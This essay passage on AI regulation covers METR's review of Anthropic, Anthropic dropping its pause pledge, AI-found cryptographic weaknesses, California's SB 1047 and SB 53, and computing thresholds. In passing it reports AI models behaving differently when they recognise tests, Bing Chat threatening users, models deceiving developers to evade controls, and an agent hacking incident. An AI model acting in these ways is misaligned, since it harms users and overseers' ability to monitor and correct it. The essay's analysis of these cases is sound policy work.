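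The same work shows how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it "plausible" that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*. METR's researchers had more access than any regulator but couldn't settle the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

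Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. METR's criticisms suggest that its staff are willing to disagree with Anthropic. The objection about authority is the most important, because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

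### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the strictest part of its if-then commitments, the promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds safety goals that are public but not binding, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

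Competition was one reason Anthropic narrowed its safety pledge. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in Shapero's (2026) *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

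Anthropic also thought that some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The third reason bears most directly on whether test results can replace injuries as grounds for regulation. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models came close to some thresholds, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. It could still adopt its own safeguards, as it did for Opus 4, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for making everyone else do the same.

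The point about competition has some force. If five developers are equally advanced and one stops, at least four-fifths of the danger remains, and more if its customers and researchers move to the others. But by pausing and giving up its best product, a company would have given governments much stronger evidence that it believed its own tests than another long report could. A promise that companies can abandon because of competition is also likely to fail when models are most capable and companies have the most to gain by continuing.

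Companies still exercised some voluntary restraint after the change. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, so in this case near misses and some actual intrusions led to a slowdown when the thresholds hadn't. Anthropic has meanwhile kept revising the policy, and lists three further versions between February and the end of May 2026.

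### A test result that governments acted on

While testing unreleased models in late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to keep internet traffic secure. The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods.

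Three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies identified themselves. They found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, according to The Rupture Brief (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both assessments could be right, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. A weakness may therefore be serious for state secrets without being an emergency for someone's bank account. Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record, but confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

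The US government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and was designed to withstand future quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that eight large technology companies made the same appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up several years, to the first half of 2027, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

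Officials responded to these findings without waiting for a theft, whereas years of biology tests had produced much less agreement. One difference is that an attack on a cipher is easy to check. A government cryptographer who knows the method can try it, and the result does not depend on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. The weaknesses also threatened governments' own secrets, and the replacement already existed, as substitutes for CFCs in spray cans had in 1978.

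Biology tests have neither advantage. Nobody can safely let a novice finish a biological weapon to confirm that a model helps, and the human immune system has no replacement. A government that believed a bad result would probably have to restrict the models, which would cost their developers far more than changing an encryption standard.

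## What evidence AI laws have asked for

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier models, although no AI catastrophe had happened and no agreed test showed that one was likely. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

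Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

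Representative Zoe Lofgren objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener that August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties and "ample evidence" of other harms, such as discrimination, which the bill largely ignored. She also noted that the bill made developers liable on the basis of standardised tests that didn't exist yet. This was her better argument, since even Anthropic later couldn't tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. She and seven other California members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

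Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". These statements are compatible if a forecast can count as evidence, and he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He also objected to the computing threshold because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. In the previous 30 days, he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks".

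### The case for evidence first

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wants more proof than Newsom did. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems. He cited two failed warnings. Many people thought OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example. Existing law would still apply in the meantime, including to fraud committed with AI. a16z makes the same demand of new federal laws in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used*.

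Casado told Fortune (2024), "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias", and said that he shouldn't have been driving the debate over SB 1047, though he was. His bias is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which is a bigger problem. If each new model makes some attack 10% easier than the last one did, no single release adds much, but ten releases make the attack 2.6 times as easy. SB 1047 dealt with this quite well. An early version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. So the bill already tested the marginal risk of each model, whereas Casado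 wanted lawmakers to meet such a test before they wrote any law.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics took a more moderate position. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). On this view, the proof required depends on how hard the policy would be to reverse, so a reporting duty would need little and a ban would need a lot. That is sensible, just as a factory owner should hesitate before installing ventilation that can't be resold.

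Narayanan and Kapoor explain their distrust of extinction risk estimates more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the car accidents that insurers use to set prices, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker, and AI catastrophe has neither. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero, and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which.

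They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This has some force against requiring AI developers to hold a licence. But a company that publishes a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who reasonably reject its belief that the model is safe and who can't opt out. Both sides' doubts may be reasonable, and the principle provides no rule for choosing between them.

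Their most practical worry is that a rule designed for one kind of future could do damage in another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be more like electricity, it would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few models with the same flaws. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. To prevent bioterrorism, for instance, they would control dangerous materials and equipment, which also works against terrorists who don't use AI. According to a Jotwell review of their essay, none of this is an argument against laws on harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

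### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and his colleagues reply that a government that waits for evidence will get a biased sample of it, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat started threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. For example, blatantly racist answers are easier to find than subtle associations between groups and traits.

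A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say these successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Like the crises that never led to nuclear war, nine safe flights are weak evidence of a low risk. Even all 24 earlier shuttle flights were compatible with a 12% chance of disaster on each, which is far too high for a flight carrying a schoolteacher. Casado's observation that powerful models have been in use for years without much trouble is also weak evidence of a low risk, especially since the models keep changing.

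Casper and colleagues consider who is asking for more evidence. They quote three statements urging caution about regulation and invite readers to guess the sources. A cancer doctor made one to Congress in 1965, about tobacco. Another comes from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress. They also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

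The undisclosed ties are a fair criticism. The guessing game is a weaker argument, because people who are right that the evidence is weak would use much the same words as people who are stalling. The US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas Lofgren was mostly right that there was no evidence of mass casualties from AI.

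Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, since the rule would improve that understanding. They list 15 candidate process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which is a duty to record harms and near misses so that others can learn from them.

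Compulsory records would also counter companies' incentive, seen in the Garcia case, to avoid studying their products' dangers. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write such dangers down. If every developer had to assess and record them, companies could no longer limit their legal risk by staying ignorant.

The distinction between process rules and substantive rules isn't perfectly clear. A required risk assessment that takes three months is a three-month ban on release, and in the earlier worked example it would add to *C*, the cost of an unnecessary rule. Process rules can also lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from learning about the products it uses.

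The academics on the two sides agree on a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies", and list transparency requirements, reports of adverse events and whistleblower protections among measures that would help however AI develops. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules, namely whether governments may limit the most dangerous models based on forecasts. Casado agrees with them less, because he wants the marginal risk understood before there are any new rules, whether evidence-seeking or substantive.

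SB 1047 would have required audits and incident reports, which would have produced some of the evidence that Lofgren found lacking. It would also have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but nobody had the evidence needed to apply that ban. Newsom vetoed the bill.

### What the enacted laws require

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Their report, as quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, found evidence that AI could contribute to chemical and biological risks. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to turn the recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

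SB 53 dropped the ban on release. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report their risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, while a draft of SB 53 asked them only to disclose whether they could. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

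| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 2025 | December 2025, then amended | June 2024 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Definition of catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Originally 100 people or $1 billion, amended to follow California | No number |
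| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code puts at 2 to 15 days |

All three laws can apply before anyone has been hurt. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to such a disaster, so developers have to plan for an event that may never happen. New York's bill originally had a stricter test, which counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Ethyl Corporation had asked for much the same standard for leaded petrol, and Judge Wright had rejected it. California also kept a test of marginal risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains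 that SB 53 excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute.

The reporting duty is the weakest part of SB 53. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some types of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The theft of weights is now reportable only if it results in death or injury. This is strange for a law whose purpose is to produce evidence early. The valve that stuck open in Ohio in 1977 injured nobody, so a rule like this would not have required anyone to report it. SB 53 does still cover one important kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe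 more likely.

Opponents have tried to weaken or override these laws. A 2025 US budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't override them itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the duties for the largest general-purpose models in place.

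### Testing the computing trigger

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can work out which side of the line a model will fall on before training it. Training text comes in short pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. So

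operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That exceeds the AI Act's threshold, but it would reach California's only if later training added another 10²⁵ operations.

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the public a way to check how well this works. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Many used "considerably less", and the figure includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post.

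So in its first year, California's threshold did not cover most of the new models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The company is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold is enough, and a reply to the LessWrong post suggests that its largest models are above it. But the duty to publish a safety report with each release applies only to models above the threshold.

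Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. (This is probably the hacking incident, also involving OpenAI, in which METR has investigated the behaviour of AI agents.) Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That expectation makes the proposal more credible.

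Like any fixed threshold, a lower one would help only until better methods let developers train equally capable models below it.

Newsom was therefore right in 2024 that a computing threshold could give a false sense of security, although he later signed a law with the same one. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, arguing that the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models. But Kaplan's disclosure shows that a threshold can also miss capable models, and then the information the law was supposed to produce is lost. If paperwork is as small a burden as Casper and colleagues think, the threshold should be well below 10²⁶.

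Other measures have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing its successors.

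Those tests are closer to what matters, but models can detect them and companies can dispute them. A reasonable compromise is to use a low computing threshold to decide which companies must test and report, and the test results to decide what else they must do. The AI Act already works partly this way, since the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

### The laws that followed injuries

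Lawmakers have also passed AI laws the usual way, after somebody was hurt. In October 2023 a student at a Texas high school used software to make fake nude pictures of classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry. She campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which became federal law 19 months later. It makes publishing such images without consent a crime and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Each step from harm to law worked in this case, because the victims knew at once that something had happened and what had caused it, and almost nobody would defend the pictures.

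The evidence behind California's law on companion chatbots was less complete. Newsom signed it in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. No jury had decided whether a chatbot caused his death. The law requires companies to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if users might be misled, follow a protocol when someone mentions suicide, and remind children at least every three hours to take a break. The legislature could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a jury would need, because a required reminder burdens a company much less than damages do.

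SB 53 and the RAISE Act came before any catastrophe of the kind they describe. The AI Act is a more mixed case. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers strengthened its rules for general-purpose models, responding to a new ability rather than to harm. The Act also bans a few uses, such as some systems that score people on their social behaviour.

The early laws mostly require documents, with exceptions like that one, while the Take It Down Act allows prison sentences. The harsher rule had more evidence behind it, as in the Clean Air Act.

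Both kinds of law cover diffuse harm poorly. SB 53 counts deaths and damage only from a single incident. If AI-assisted scams took $400 each from three million people, the total would be $1.2 billion, but three million separate frauds probably wouldn't count as one incident. Losing $400 also probably wouldn't lead anyone to campaign for a new law the way Berry did.
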